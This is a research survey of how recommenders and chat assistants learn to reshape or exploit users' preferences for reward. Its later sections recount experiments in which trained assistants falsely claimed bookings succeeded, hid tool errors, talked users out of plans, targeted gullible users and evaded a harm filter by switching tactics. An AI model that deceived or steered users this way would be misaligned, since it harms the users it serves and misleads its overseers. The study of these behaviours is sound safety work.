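*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws this loop as a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the system's decision, facts about the world and the score, and arrows showing what affects what. Here the decision is which posts to show. One arrow runs from the posts directly to the clicks, because people click on what they like. Another runs from the posts to the user's influenced opinions, and a third from those opinions to the clicks. The user's original opinions have a separate node, which the posts cannot affect.

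*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that there is an incentive to control the user's opinions only if the content influences those opinions and the influenced opinions affect the score. In the paper's diagram, a path of arrows must lead from the decision through the opinions to the score.

The exact definition compares two expected scores. Let $U$ be the score, $X$ the user's opinions and $\mathrm{pa}^D$ what the system knows when it chooses. The system has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every best policy $\pi^*$, there is an alternative choice $d$ such that

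$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

The term $U_{X_d}$ is the score the system would get if it showed the posts it actually shows, but to a user with the opinions that $d$ would have produced. As an example with invented figures, suppose the best policy shows angry political posts, which make the user angry, and the user clicks on 60% of them. If the user had instead been in the mood that cooking videos would have produced, they would have clicked on 40% of the same posts. The 20-point difference comes entirely from the change in the user's state of mind, so the incentive exists.

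This is narrower than the influence incentive used so far, which also includes side effects that don't affect the score. The diagram's arrows show only that an incentive is possible. Whether it exists, and how strong it is, depends on the numerical values of the relationships the arrows represent.

A designer can do little about the first condition, since almost any content influences people. The second is easier to change. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The recommender then gets no reward for changing the user's mind, but it is still rewarded for finding suitable posts. The predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts, which the designer could ensure by training the model on how people respond to single posts. Carey and colleagues add that removing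 the incentive to influence one variable helps little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. A recommender with no incentive to change a user's opinions might still have an incentive to change the user's mood, with much the same result.

This repair has the same weakness as any score tied to an old goal. If a user becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed, a recommender scored on the old model will keep showing very little of it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) raise this objection in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, and doubt that anyone yet knows how to update such a model for natural changes without including the changes the recommender caused. Path-specific objectives, covered later with the other scoring rules, also remove the reward for influence through the user.

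### Users who are easier to predict

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known version of the worry in a 2019 talk. In the passage that Carey and colleagues quote, he says that reinforcement learning changes the state of the world to maximize reward, and that for a social media feed the world is the user's brain. He says the system "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable", so that it can more reliably send you things you will click on.

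A feed can get more clicks from users whose choices are easier to predict. Suppose one user clicks on 30% of posts about sport, music and politics alike, while another clicks on 70% of political posts and 5% of the rest. The second user is slightly less interested in the three topics on average, but a feed that shows only political posts gets more than twice as many clicks from that user as from the first. A feed scored on clicks would therefore gain by turning the first user into the second. Carey and colleagues suggest that strong emotion could have this effect, because it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

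Users can also be easy to satisfy for reasons unrelated to predictability. For example, a platform may have more content for some tastes than for others.

Russell's claim is about what reinforcement learning rewards. It doesn't show that a recommender would learn to act on that reward, which researchers have tested mostly in simulations.

### When selection among learners undoes short-sightedness

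Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that adding another layer of training can lead a recommender to change its users, even if it optimizes only for the next click and so seems to have no reason to. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users like or which users stay.

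A hidden incentive is one that a learner would not act on even with unlimited capacity and training. Training a learner only on its immediate reward is meant to hide the incentive to influence users.

The extra layer in the main experiments is population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and compares their results at regular intervals. It then replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still learns only from its immediate reward. But if one happens to change its surroundings in a way that improves its later results, the extra layer copies it.

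Krueger and colleagues first tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now, while cooperating makes the next step worth a full point more. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 a step and one that always cooperates earns 0, but an agent that considers only the current step should defect every time. Agents trained without the outer loop did so, while large populations trained with it often learned to cooperate, and more frequent comparisons made this more likely. In a second test, a predictor could make a bad guess that reduced the randomness of a later target, and the outer loop again favoured giving up accuracy now to improve it later.

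Cooperation sometimes appeared even when the outer loop compared the agents after every step, so a longer view cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because of a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago and is therefore receiving the benefit now, so cooperation is associated with higher immediate rewards without causing them. In three of five runs, Q-learning made the same mistake and kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though it had no outer loop in this test and gave future rewards no weight.

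Krueger and colleagues' third experiment was a toy news feed. At each step, a user of some type arrives, and a small neural network predicts which type of article the user will click on and puts one in the top position. By assumption, users become more interested in whatever topic appears at the top, and more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked it. The researchers ran 20 trials with the outer loop and 20 without, using the same random seeds for both. Each population had 20 learners, and every ten steps the outer loop compared how accurately they predicted clicks.

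The outer loop made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and made those interests change more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up almost the whole audience. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Below that level, the outer loop produced less change than ordinary training, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could benefit from influencing their users.

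The simulated users were bound to change, so the experiment doesn't measure how readily real users do. It does show that changing the training procedure can increase influence on users even when the score stays the same. Krueger and colleagues note that training on human feedback carries a similar risk. When a developer tests versions of an assistant on live users and keeps the one with the best ratings, that selection works like an outer loop. It can favour a version that made its own users easier to please, even if training rewarded only single replies.

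Moving learners between environments, so that each one's influence benefits the next learner, greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests. A developer could similarly assign each user to a different version of the system every day. But this remedy did not work well in the toy news feed, so it is not reliable.

### Thirty recommendations to a simulated voter

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender that plans ahead and needs no outer loop. They distinguish user tampering that a system could learn from tampering that it exploits. A system could learn to tamper only if influencing the user's preferences would raise its reward. To test whether it exploits that influence, they compare the trained policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies would recommend different things in any situation, the system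 is exploiting its influence. One could apply the same test to an assistant by training a second copy on simulated users whose goals cannot change.

They also argue that this problem differs from reward tampering. A recommender's reward function is usually a fixed rule, such as one point per click. Influencing the user doesn't change that rule, but it does change the environment, in particular how the user will respond next. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering assume that what the system observes does not depend on the user's hidden preferences. A recommender cannot meet that condition, because it learns what people like from how they respond.

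In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the system makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. Training used five users, from "strong left" to "strong right", each with a probability of clicking on each type of post. The strong left user, for example, starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Showing left-wing users a right-wing post makes them more likely to click on left-wing posts from then on, up to a limit of 75%, and the reverse holds for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

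The paper doesn't give the average size of the effect, but an invented figure shows how exploiting it can increase clicks. Suppose each opposing post multiplies the chance of a later click by 1.1. If the system shows the strong-left user 30 left-wing posts, it gets 12 clicks on average. If it shows seven right-wing posts first, it gets only 0.7 clicks from those, but the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post then reaches the 75% limit. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, get 17.25 clicks, which brings the total to about 18.

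The trained policy had three phases. For left-wing users, the system spent most of the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their political leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, although users clicked on few of them. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts to these users, who had by then become more partisan. For right-wing users, the pattern was the same with left-wing and right-wing posts swapped. The centrist user's preferences could not change in this model, and the system showed what that user already liked. The same phases appeared with four kinds of users who were not included in training, and retraining produced nearly the same policy each time.

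A cruder policy did about as well. It recommended posts at random for the first ten steps, then stuck with whichever source had drawn the most clicks per post. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that safer policies can get similar rewards, which makes it more worrying that training kept finding the unsafe one. They acknowledge that the crude policy may polarize a few users by accident, and this effect could be large. Ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, which would raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking from 40% to 53%, using the invented figure above. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clicks a recommender would lose by leaving its users' opinions alone.

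Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which a recommender could increase engagement by polarizing users, and a simple form of Q-learning learned to do so. They chose this algorithm because it provably converges on the best policy. The larger systems that companies use have no such guarantee and might settle on something harmless. It remains unclear how often real platforms offer such an opportunity, and whether a larger system would find it among millions of items.

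### Estimating how a feed would change its users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to predict how a recommender would shift users' preferences before a company releases it. They represent a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and each item as a list $x$ of the same length. The user's engagement with the item is $u_t^\top x$, which is large when the two lists match.

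Platforms cannot observe a user's preferences $u_t$ directly, but they have logs of what they offered each person and what the person chose. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from the user's history. They assumed a rule for how people choose given their preferences, and used it to turn each estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice. By learning to predict the logged choices over time, the network also learns how preferences change.

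The trained network can then simulate how users would respond to a new recommender before anyone has used it. The network estimates a user's preferences, the recommender offers some items, and the network predicts which one the user picks. The simulation adds that choice to the user's history and repeats the cycle. After simulating many users, the designer can see how the new recommender would change preferences across the population.

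Carroll and colleagues list a few preference changes that they consider reasonably safe and measure how far a recommender departs from them. They do not try to define which changes are good or bad. The simplest safe change is none. Another is a natural preference shift, ideally the way people would change if they could see all available content and choose freely. Since nobody has data on such people, the researchers instead use the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random.

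To measure the departure, they take the items a user chose under the new recommender and value them twice, once by the preferences the user came to have and once by the safe ones:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

If $D$ is large, the user enjoys the items only because the recommender changed the user's tastes. Measuring $D$ for the traveller steered onto the easy weekend would mean comparing their current rating of the trip with the rating they would have given if the assistant hadn't interfered.

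### The three recommenders compared

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, partly because researchers can know users' true preferences only in a simulation. The users start with similar tastes and drift toward tastes they expect the feed to serve well. Users whose tastes fall in two regions of the taste space choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The training data consisted of 7,500 logs of ten choices each.

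A recommender that maximized long-term engagement gathered users tightly in one region, far from where they began. A myopic one pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Users given random recommendations stayed more spread out and drifted toward the opposite region.

The team then trained recommenders on a penalized objective, which gives equal weight to the chosen items' value under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. The table shows the results when training and evaluation had access to the true simulated users. RL stands for reinforcement learning over the whole sequence of recommendations.

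| Value of the chosen items by | Myopic | RL | Penalized myopic | Penalized RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| The natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| All three added together | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Ordinary RL scored highest on engagement, but a user whose preferences had developed naturally would have given its choices a negative value. On the sum of all three measures, ordinary RL did 35% worse than the myopic recommender, which did 40% worse than penalized RL. Measured against natural preferences, $D$ was 8.58 for ordinary RL, 3.70 for the myopic recommender and 0.71 for penalized RL.

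Penalized RL was trained to maximize the sum, so its having the highest sum is expected. The percentages also depend on weighting the three measures equally. Ordinary RL would beat the penalized version only if engagement counted more than five times as much as each of the other two measures.

In a more practical test, without access to the true users, Carroll and colleagues trained a penalized recommender entirely on the network's simulated users. By the true preferences, it scored 15.52, almost as high as before. The network's estimates were less accurate for bad recommenders. For an ordinary RL recommender trained in the same way, the network's estimate was 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36. The ranking was still correct, but a company relying on the network would have thought the worst option about twice as good as it was.

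### What the penalty costs

The penalty reduced the RL recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company paid by advertisers would probably disagree. A company that still uses a myopic recommender would lose less by switching, because its engagement is only 5.71. Adding the penalty to the myopic recommender improved it on every measure, including engagement, though Carroll and colleagues describe the penalized version's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

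The penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome, since no list of safe changes is complete. If a feed suggests opera and someone comes to love it, that person's preferences have moved away from both baselines. Using the initial preferences as the only baseline would also bring back lock-in. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing a system's reason to change people's preferences is different from giving it a reason to preserve them. They say that removing the reason for change is often better, because good arguments and evidence should be able to change minds.

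The method also depends on the right rule for how people choose. The estimates held up fairly well when the team deliberately used a wrong rule, and errors in predicting choices gave some warning that the rule was wrong. Real people are harder to model than the simulated ones, whose tastes responded only to what they expected the feed to offer. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that an RL recommender would act on its incentive, and they say this won't hold in every real setting.

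### Experiments on real feeds

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of unwanted influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Field experiments have since measured parts of it.

During the 2020 US election, academic researchers and Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with posts in reverse chronological order for three months (Guess et al., 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly. Another experiment cut the content that 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, which had no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes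 (Nyhan et al., 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*).

Later experiments on X did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing them more or fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms changed their feelings about that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, while switching the other way had no comparable effect.

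All four experiments went beyond exposure and engagement by asking people about their attitudes. But opinions about a party or a policy differ from preferences for certain content, which the simulations track and feeds are rewarded for satisfying. The closest evidence of a changed preference comes from the study by Gauthier and colleagues, in which users on the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the ranking was switched off. Following an account is a way of asking for more of its content, which may also explain why switching off the ranking had so little effect. The null results from 2020 may have a similar explanation. Those users had spent years with ranked feeds, and three months without one would not necessarily undo any effects the feeds had already had.

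A system that ranked posts purely by the chance of an immediate click could have produced all of these results as a side effect, so they don't show that a feed had learned to change people to get later clicks. To find out, researchers would need to compare feeds trained with different time horizons on the same platform and measure over months what their users come to want.

### From a ranked feed to a conversation

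An assistant can meet both conditions in the diagram, because its messages influence what users ask for, and under many scoring rules users' later requests or ratings determine the score. It could also follow the polarizing recommender's three phases in conversation, by asking a traveller a few questions, talking them out of the hard weekend and then booking the easy one. A good assistant also asks questions and makes bookings, so the persuasion in between is harder to notice.

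A feed can only choose from what other people have made, and it influences users gradually, through many items. An assistant writes its messages for one person and can answer that person's objections. It might achieve in one paragraph what takes a feed several posts, so a short horizon protects the user less. However, a user can see an assistant's argument and dispute it, while the user of a feed rarely knows what the ranking left out.

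Assistants also take actions that have results outside the user's mind, whereas a feed's whole outcome is the click. In τ-bench, for example, a program can check whether a booking exists without asking how the traveller feels. This gives designers of assistants a way, mostly unavailable to designers of feeds, to break the second condition.

Users tell assistants what they want, which makes it easier to detect changes in their goals. To estimate preferences that no user had stated, Carroll and colleagues needed thousands of logs and an assumed rule for how users choose, while an assistant can save the opening message and compare the result with it. That message may be vague or mistaken, but the user writes it before the assistant has said anything. Feeds have no real equivalent because most of their users never make a request.

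The natural-shift baseline transfers least well to assistants. People can still find things they like in a feed that picks posts at random, but an assistant that replied at random would be useless. If a traveller gave up on it, the designer would learn nothing about how travel plans change without steering. The neutral report of available weekends, suggested earlier as a default, would be a better baseline, but someone has to decide what counts as neutral, including which weekend to list first.

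## Training experiments with language-model assistants

The simulated recommenders learned to change their users because their designers had built users who could change and a score that rewarded changing them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, describes a comparable test on language-model assistants in 2024. They trained small chat models on the ratings of simulated users, in settings that included a booking assistant much like the traveller's.

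Most runs used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The team repeated them with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion. These models are all small by current standards, but their developers had already trained them to avoid harmful answers. Before the experiment, Llama behaved well in almost every setting.

### A training loop built on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

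In each round, the assistant holds conversations with simulated users. A second language model, the rater, puts itself in the user's place and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The team doesn't take a single number from the rater. It reads off the probability $P(k)$ that the rater gives to each rating $k$ and uses the average,

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,P(k).$$

The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations get a thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth get a thumbs-down. Training then uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. This method suits the data because it doesn't need two answers to the same question, which real users rarely supply. The updated assistant starts the next round with new prompts, and training continues until the ratings stop rising.

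Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 starting prompts for four settings.

| Setting | What the user brings | Starting prompts | Replies per conversation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful habit or urge, such as gambling or theft | 76,800 | 1 | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | 12,800 | 2 | To hide a failure or discourage the booking |
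| Action advice | Doubts about trying something risky | 25,600 | 2 | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | 12,800 | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The training loop includes no instruction to lie or manipulate. The assistant has to produce a deceptive or manipulative reply by chance before a rating can reinforce it, and its earlier safety training makes that unlikely. Williams and colleagues were surprised that harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

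In the therapy-talk and political-questions settings, the assistant learned to please users who already had a wish or an opinion, which is harmful but doesn't reshape their goals. The other two settings come closer to goal reshaping because the assistant could gain by changing what the user decided to do.

### The booking tool that always fails

Each booking conversation begins just after the assistant has called a search tool that returned an error. By then, the user has described a plan and given the details the assistant asked for. In one prompt, the user wants to take their parents to the musical *Hamilton* for their anniversary, and the tool can't connect to its database. The tool fails every time, and the user sees neither the call nor the error.

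An honest assistant would report the problem and suggest trying again later. The simulated users tended to rate such replies badly, and the rater's instructions include the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." The trained assistant avoided the bad rating by claiming that the booking had gone through, by asking for more details as if it had never called the tool, or by trying to talk the user out of the plan with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

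The last of these is an attempt at goal reshaping. The assistant cannot meet the original request, just as it could not with the sold-out weekend, but it can still get a better rating for its latest reply by giving the user second thoughts about New York. A user with doubts has less reason to ask about the tickets, and the assistant can always satisfy one who no longer wants to go.

The set-up pushes the assistant in this direction. Its instructions state that its main aim is to give users a great experience, and that users won't know about an error unless the assistant mentions it. The error-message template also ends with an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error. An assistant that loses points for mentioning the error and isn't allowed to suggest a booking has little left to talk about except reasons to do something else. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation,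 because the model mostly behaved well with the same instructions before training.

Williams and colleagues chart the rates of lying and discouragement before and after training, without giving percentages in the text. GPT-4o-mini scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for each behaviour, and the charts show the share of conversations that scored above the midpoint. For discouragement, any reply that mentioned the failure got the lowest score, while bringing up alternatives without mentioning it counted as a mild case. A low discouragement rate therefore means that the assistant was open about the error or didn't push the user. A reply such as "the search is down, have you thought about June?" doesn't count as discouragement, because it mentions the failure.

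The booking results measure what the assistant tried to do. They are evidence that it learned to steer users, but not that it changed anyone's goal, because the team didn't report how many simulated users gave up their trips.

### Advice that changes the user's decision

Action advice does record the user's decision. In one example, a stressed user has heard that online bingo is a good way to unwind but worries it could lead to heavier gambling. After the assistant's first reply, another model estimates how likely the user is to play. The simulation then chooses at random whether the user plays, with odds that depend on that estimate, and the user reports back on how it went.

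The simulated users are designed to enjoy the risk if they take it, which can raise their rating of the assistant's next reply. An assistant that nudges an undecided user toward bingo therefore tends to score better. The trained assistant left out the drawbacks of the risky choice, and many more simulated users went ahead with it. This is the only one of the four settings in which the experiment measured both the assistant's influence and its effect on the user's choice.

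The weak point is the assumption that trying the risky thing makes people happy with the assistant. Williams and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but they argue that an assistant could learn to recognize the users most likely to enjoy the experience in the short term and encourage only them.

### What happened when a filter removed the lies

A developer who discovered the lying would probably try to remove it from the training data. The team tested this by having GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto the harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried adding vetoed replies to the thumbs-down group instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits of the strict scale and the extra thumbs-down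 examples were not additive when the two were combined.

In the booking setting, the filter had access to the tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. It stopped the assistant from learning to claim falsely that a booking had succeeded. But the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking, and the filter usually let this through. This may have been worse for users, who would eventually have discovered a missing ticket but might never suspect that the assistant had talked them out of booking because of a database error.

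One prompt in the paper shows the difference clearly. A user is considering Bali but worries about mischievous monkeys at the temples, having once lost an ice cream to a seagull. The flight search fails. The team asked three versions of the model to write out their reasoning before replying:

- The original model planned to apologize for the error.
- The model trained on ratings alone planned to praise Bali's beaches and keep quiet about the error, because "Mentioning the error is not helpful."
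- The model trained with the filter planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys.

The last reply would look considerate to anyone reading the conversation without the tool's output, because the user did bring up the monkeys and a good travel agent might well respond to that. It is steering because it scored well in training for a reason unrelated to the monkeys.

The filter removed the reward for lying, but admitting the failure still drew a low rating, so training settled on the highest-rated behaviour that the filter allowed. This other way of influencing users emerged in a separate training run that included the filter. Although the change looks intentional, the result doesn't show that a finished assistant would switch tactics by itself.

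Filtering failed differently in therapy talk. The filter flagged most of the harmful replies, and by the end it was rejecting nearly every conversation, yet the assistant still learned to give harmful replies. Williams and colleagues think it extrapolated from the borderline replies that remained. If slightly indulgent replies consistently get better ratings than slightly firmer ones, the assistant can learn to be more and more indulgent without training on an extreme example. For goal reshaping, this would mean that deleting the conversations in which an assistant openly pressures a traveller may not be enough, because the assistant could learn the same behavior from a steady preference for replies that mention the easy weekend a little earlier.

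### Steering only the users who can be steered

In those runs every simulated user gave feedback that an assistant could exploit. The team then relaxed this assumption for therapy talk, where it was least plausible. Some users wanted the assistant to approve of their harmful behaviour, while the rest wanted it to help them stop. The assistant also saw notes on each user's character, which described the first group as gullible or dependent on it and the second as independent.

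Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat everyone else properly. The group's size made almost no difference to how badly its members fared. Williams and colleagues suspect that the number of these users in the data matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if only a small fraction of its training text mentions the city.

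An assistant can raise its score by steering only susceptible users, even when steering everyone would lower it. Suppose that 2% of travellers always switch to the easy weekend after a few remarks about crowds, that the others never do, and that the remarks lower the score by 0.05 points with anyone who hears them (figures invented here, with the same booking chances as before). Steering everyone changes the average score by 0.02 × 0.6 − 0.05 = −0.038, so an assistant that treats all travellers alike scores higher by steering no one. If it can recognize the 2%, steering only them raises the average by 0.02 × (0.6 − 0.05) = 0.011. A company that looked at average complaints would hardly notice the steering, since 98% of its users would never hear the remarks.

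The assistant didn't need a description of anyone's character to do this. In follow-up runs, half of the users gave exploitable feedback, and the team changed the clues:

- When the only difference was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. One possible reason is that the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
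- When the clues lay in subtle differences between opening messages, the assistant struggled to tell users apart in one turn but had no trouble in two.
- When the opening messages were identical, it had to find out during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

An assistant that remembers its users would have far more information about them. One purpose of the notes was to represent what a model could learn about someone over a very long conversation.

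### Why the usual safeguards missed it

The team also mixed standard safety data into each round, using two public collections of human judgements about which of two answers is less harmful. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples.

After training, the models' scores on public tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often barely changed. Scores rose slightly for models trained on therapy talk or political questions with only exploitable users, but matched the original model's when 2% of users were exploitable. For action advice, measured sycophancy fell while the harmful behaviour increased. Safety data improved the therapy model's scores without making it much safer, so a developer relying on these tests could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

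The tests partly explain this. One sycophancy test measures whether the assistant changes its answers to quiz questions when the user adds a guess. Another measures whether its comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics become more positive when the user claims to like the work. Neither includes a failed booking or a user who can be talked out of a plan. In reply to a reader, the team guessed that the scores would get much worse if the prompts included the clues that identify exploitable users.

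The habits also appeared outside the setting that produced them. A model trained on action advice lied consistently about failed bookings, although it had never trained on any. Tests closer to actual use would be more likely to catch such behavior. The most direct test is to inspect the model's replies to prompts like those it trained on, but only the developer can easily do that, and even a capable judge often missed the subtler cases in the booking and advice settings.

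Reading the model's written reasoning is of limited help. In the booking example it revealed a plan to keep quiet about the error, but in therapy conversations it almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. In one deliberately extreme prompt, thousands of doctors were certain that a drug would kill the user, yet the model recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts. The team had trained the model only on its replies, so the distortion in its reasoning came from that training. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, which makes it weak evidence of intent.

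### How far the experiment reaches

The most serious limit is that language models played the users and also rated the replies. Their instructions stated what each user would like. In therapy talk, for example, an exploitable user wanted approval for overspending. The experiment therefore can't show how often real feedback rewards manipulation. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge. They add that the targeting result makes realism less important, because a small minority of users with exploitable feedback would be enough for it to emerge. Repeatedly releasing these models to real people would have been expensive and, in some settings, unethical.

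That reply works well for therapy talk, where exploitable users are a minority. In the booking setting, every user is exploitable because none of them can see the tool fail. That setting is unrealistic because the tool never works. If searches usually succeeded, the assistant would earn most of its good ratings honestly, and any habit of discouraging users would have to develop from the few conversations in which the search failed. The targeting result suggests that this is possible, since the assistant can see the error message and needs no other clue about when to change its behaviour. The team didn't report a run with a tool that fails only occasionally.

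The conversations were also very short, although the theory of changing goals predicts that influence is often rewarded only over longer horizons. The team tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. The team attributes this to its training method and expects better methods to make manipulation more effective. That may be right, but the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the prediction about long conversations. It does show that one or two replies are enough for harmful behavior to emerge when the user rates each reply immediately.

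Some results suggest that the findings don't depend on one method or model. A simpler method that imitates only the best-rated conversations produced similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably. The Gemma models learned the behaviour at every size, with less tuning of the training settings. The team also cites a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. Those judges were real people, but the models changed the judges' beliefs about whether an answer was correct, not what the judges wanted.

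These experiments don't establish what a much larger assistant would do. Its safety training might be harder to override, but the assistant would probably also be better at identifying what pleases each user.

### Simulated users with a goal written in advance

By 2026, researchers at universities and large companies were training assistants on whole conversations with simulated users. They aimed to make assistants more helpful, and none of the work described here set out to study the steering of users' goals. But each experiment has to specify what the simulated user wants and what the reward depends on, and these choices determine whether an assistant could get a higher reward by changing the user's goal.

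*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) fixes the user's goal before the conversation starts. A language model summarizes what each user was trying to achieve in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A simulated user receives this summary and talks to the assistant for up to five turns, while the assistant sees only the conversation. Two other models then read the summary and the whole conversation, and each gives a score from 0 to 10. The reward is the average of the two scores.

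This scoring is close to the initial-reward rule and, like τ-bench, gives no credit for steering as long as the judges keep to the written goal. A lenient judge might accept a simulated user's agreement as success. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant can learn to exploit a particular judge's biases, so they used different models as judges in their evaluation.

The written goal may also reflect ChatGPT's earlier influence, because the summary is based on a conversation in which ChatGPT had already been replying. If ChatGPT had talked someone into a different plan halfway through, the summary might record the new plan as the person's original goal. A goal written before any assistant has spoken, like the instructions in τ-bench, avoids this problem.

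*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, from Google Research and Georgia Tech, also gives the simulated user a written goal, but the reward can come from the simulated user's ratings instead of from that goal. Before each new message, the simulated user privately assesses the assistant's last reply and rates it from 1 to 5. The assistant is then trained to maximize a form of real-time reward, the average of these ratings over the conversation.

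The written goal should anchor the ratings, but the ratings aren't checked against it afterwards. If the simulated traveller came to like the easy weekend, its ratings could rise while its written goal stayed the same. The designers also excluded judgements that real users couldn't make. This makes the simulation more realistic, but a hidden booking error wouldn't lower the rating. Both features resemble those that rewarded concealment in the booking experiment.

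The results make this kind of reward attractive to developers. A small assistant trained on the simulated user's ratings satisfied 41.4% of the requirements on a test of difficult real requests, compared with 41.1% when a separate judge provided the reward and 28.8% before training. Using the simulated user's ratings also cut the computation by more than half. But in this test the assistant writes a single reply, which other models check against a fixed list of requirements, so the score doesn't measure whether the assistant has learned to influence people over several turns. The simulated user's ratings are also only a rough guide to real opinion. For the simulator used in training, their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.38 (1 would mean identical rankings).

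### Simulated users who change their demands

Real users change their minds, and newer simulators try to reproduce this. In *MIMESIS*, work done at Meta, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations and on 13 kinds of behaviour that can make people hard to help. These include refusing to answer clarifying questions and "incremental goalpost shifting", in which the user's demands change as the conversation goes on.

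As with the news feed, a changing goal gives the assistant an incentive to steer it only if the assistant can influence the goal and the reward changes with it. Phan and colleagues taught the simulator these behaviours by assigning it one to display in a customer-service conversation and rewarding it for doing so naturally, at a suitable moment, and consistently with the facts of the case. The shifting demands are therefore a difficulty the assistant has to cope with, much like the preferences in the assistance game whose sequence was fixed in advance. A persuasive assistant might still influence the simulator, which responds to what the assistant writes, but the simulator's training was not designed to make it persuadable in the way people are.

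The team froze the simulator and used it to train an assistant, with a reward that depends on the task. They then added coaching, in which another model reads the simulated user's private thoughts and next message and writes a short note on how the assistant could have done better. Training strengthens the parts of the assistant's reply that look more likely given the note. With coaching, the average score across nine unfamiliar simulated users rose from 29.54 to 31.09. An assistant trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user scored 26.10.

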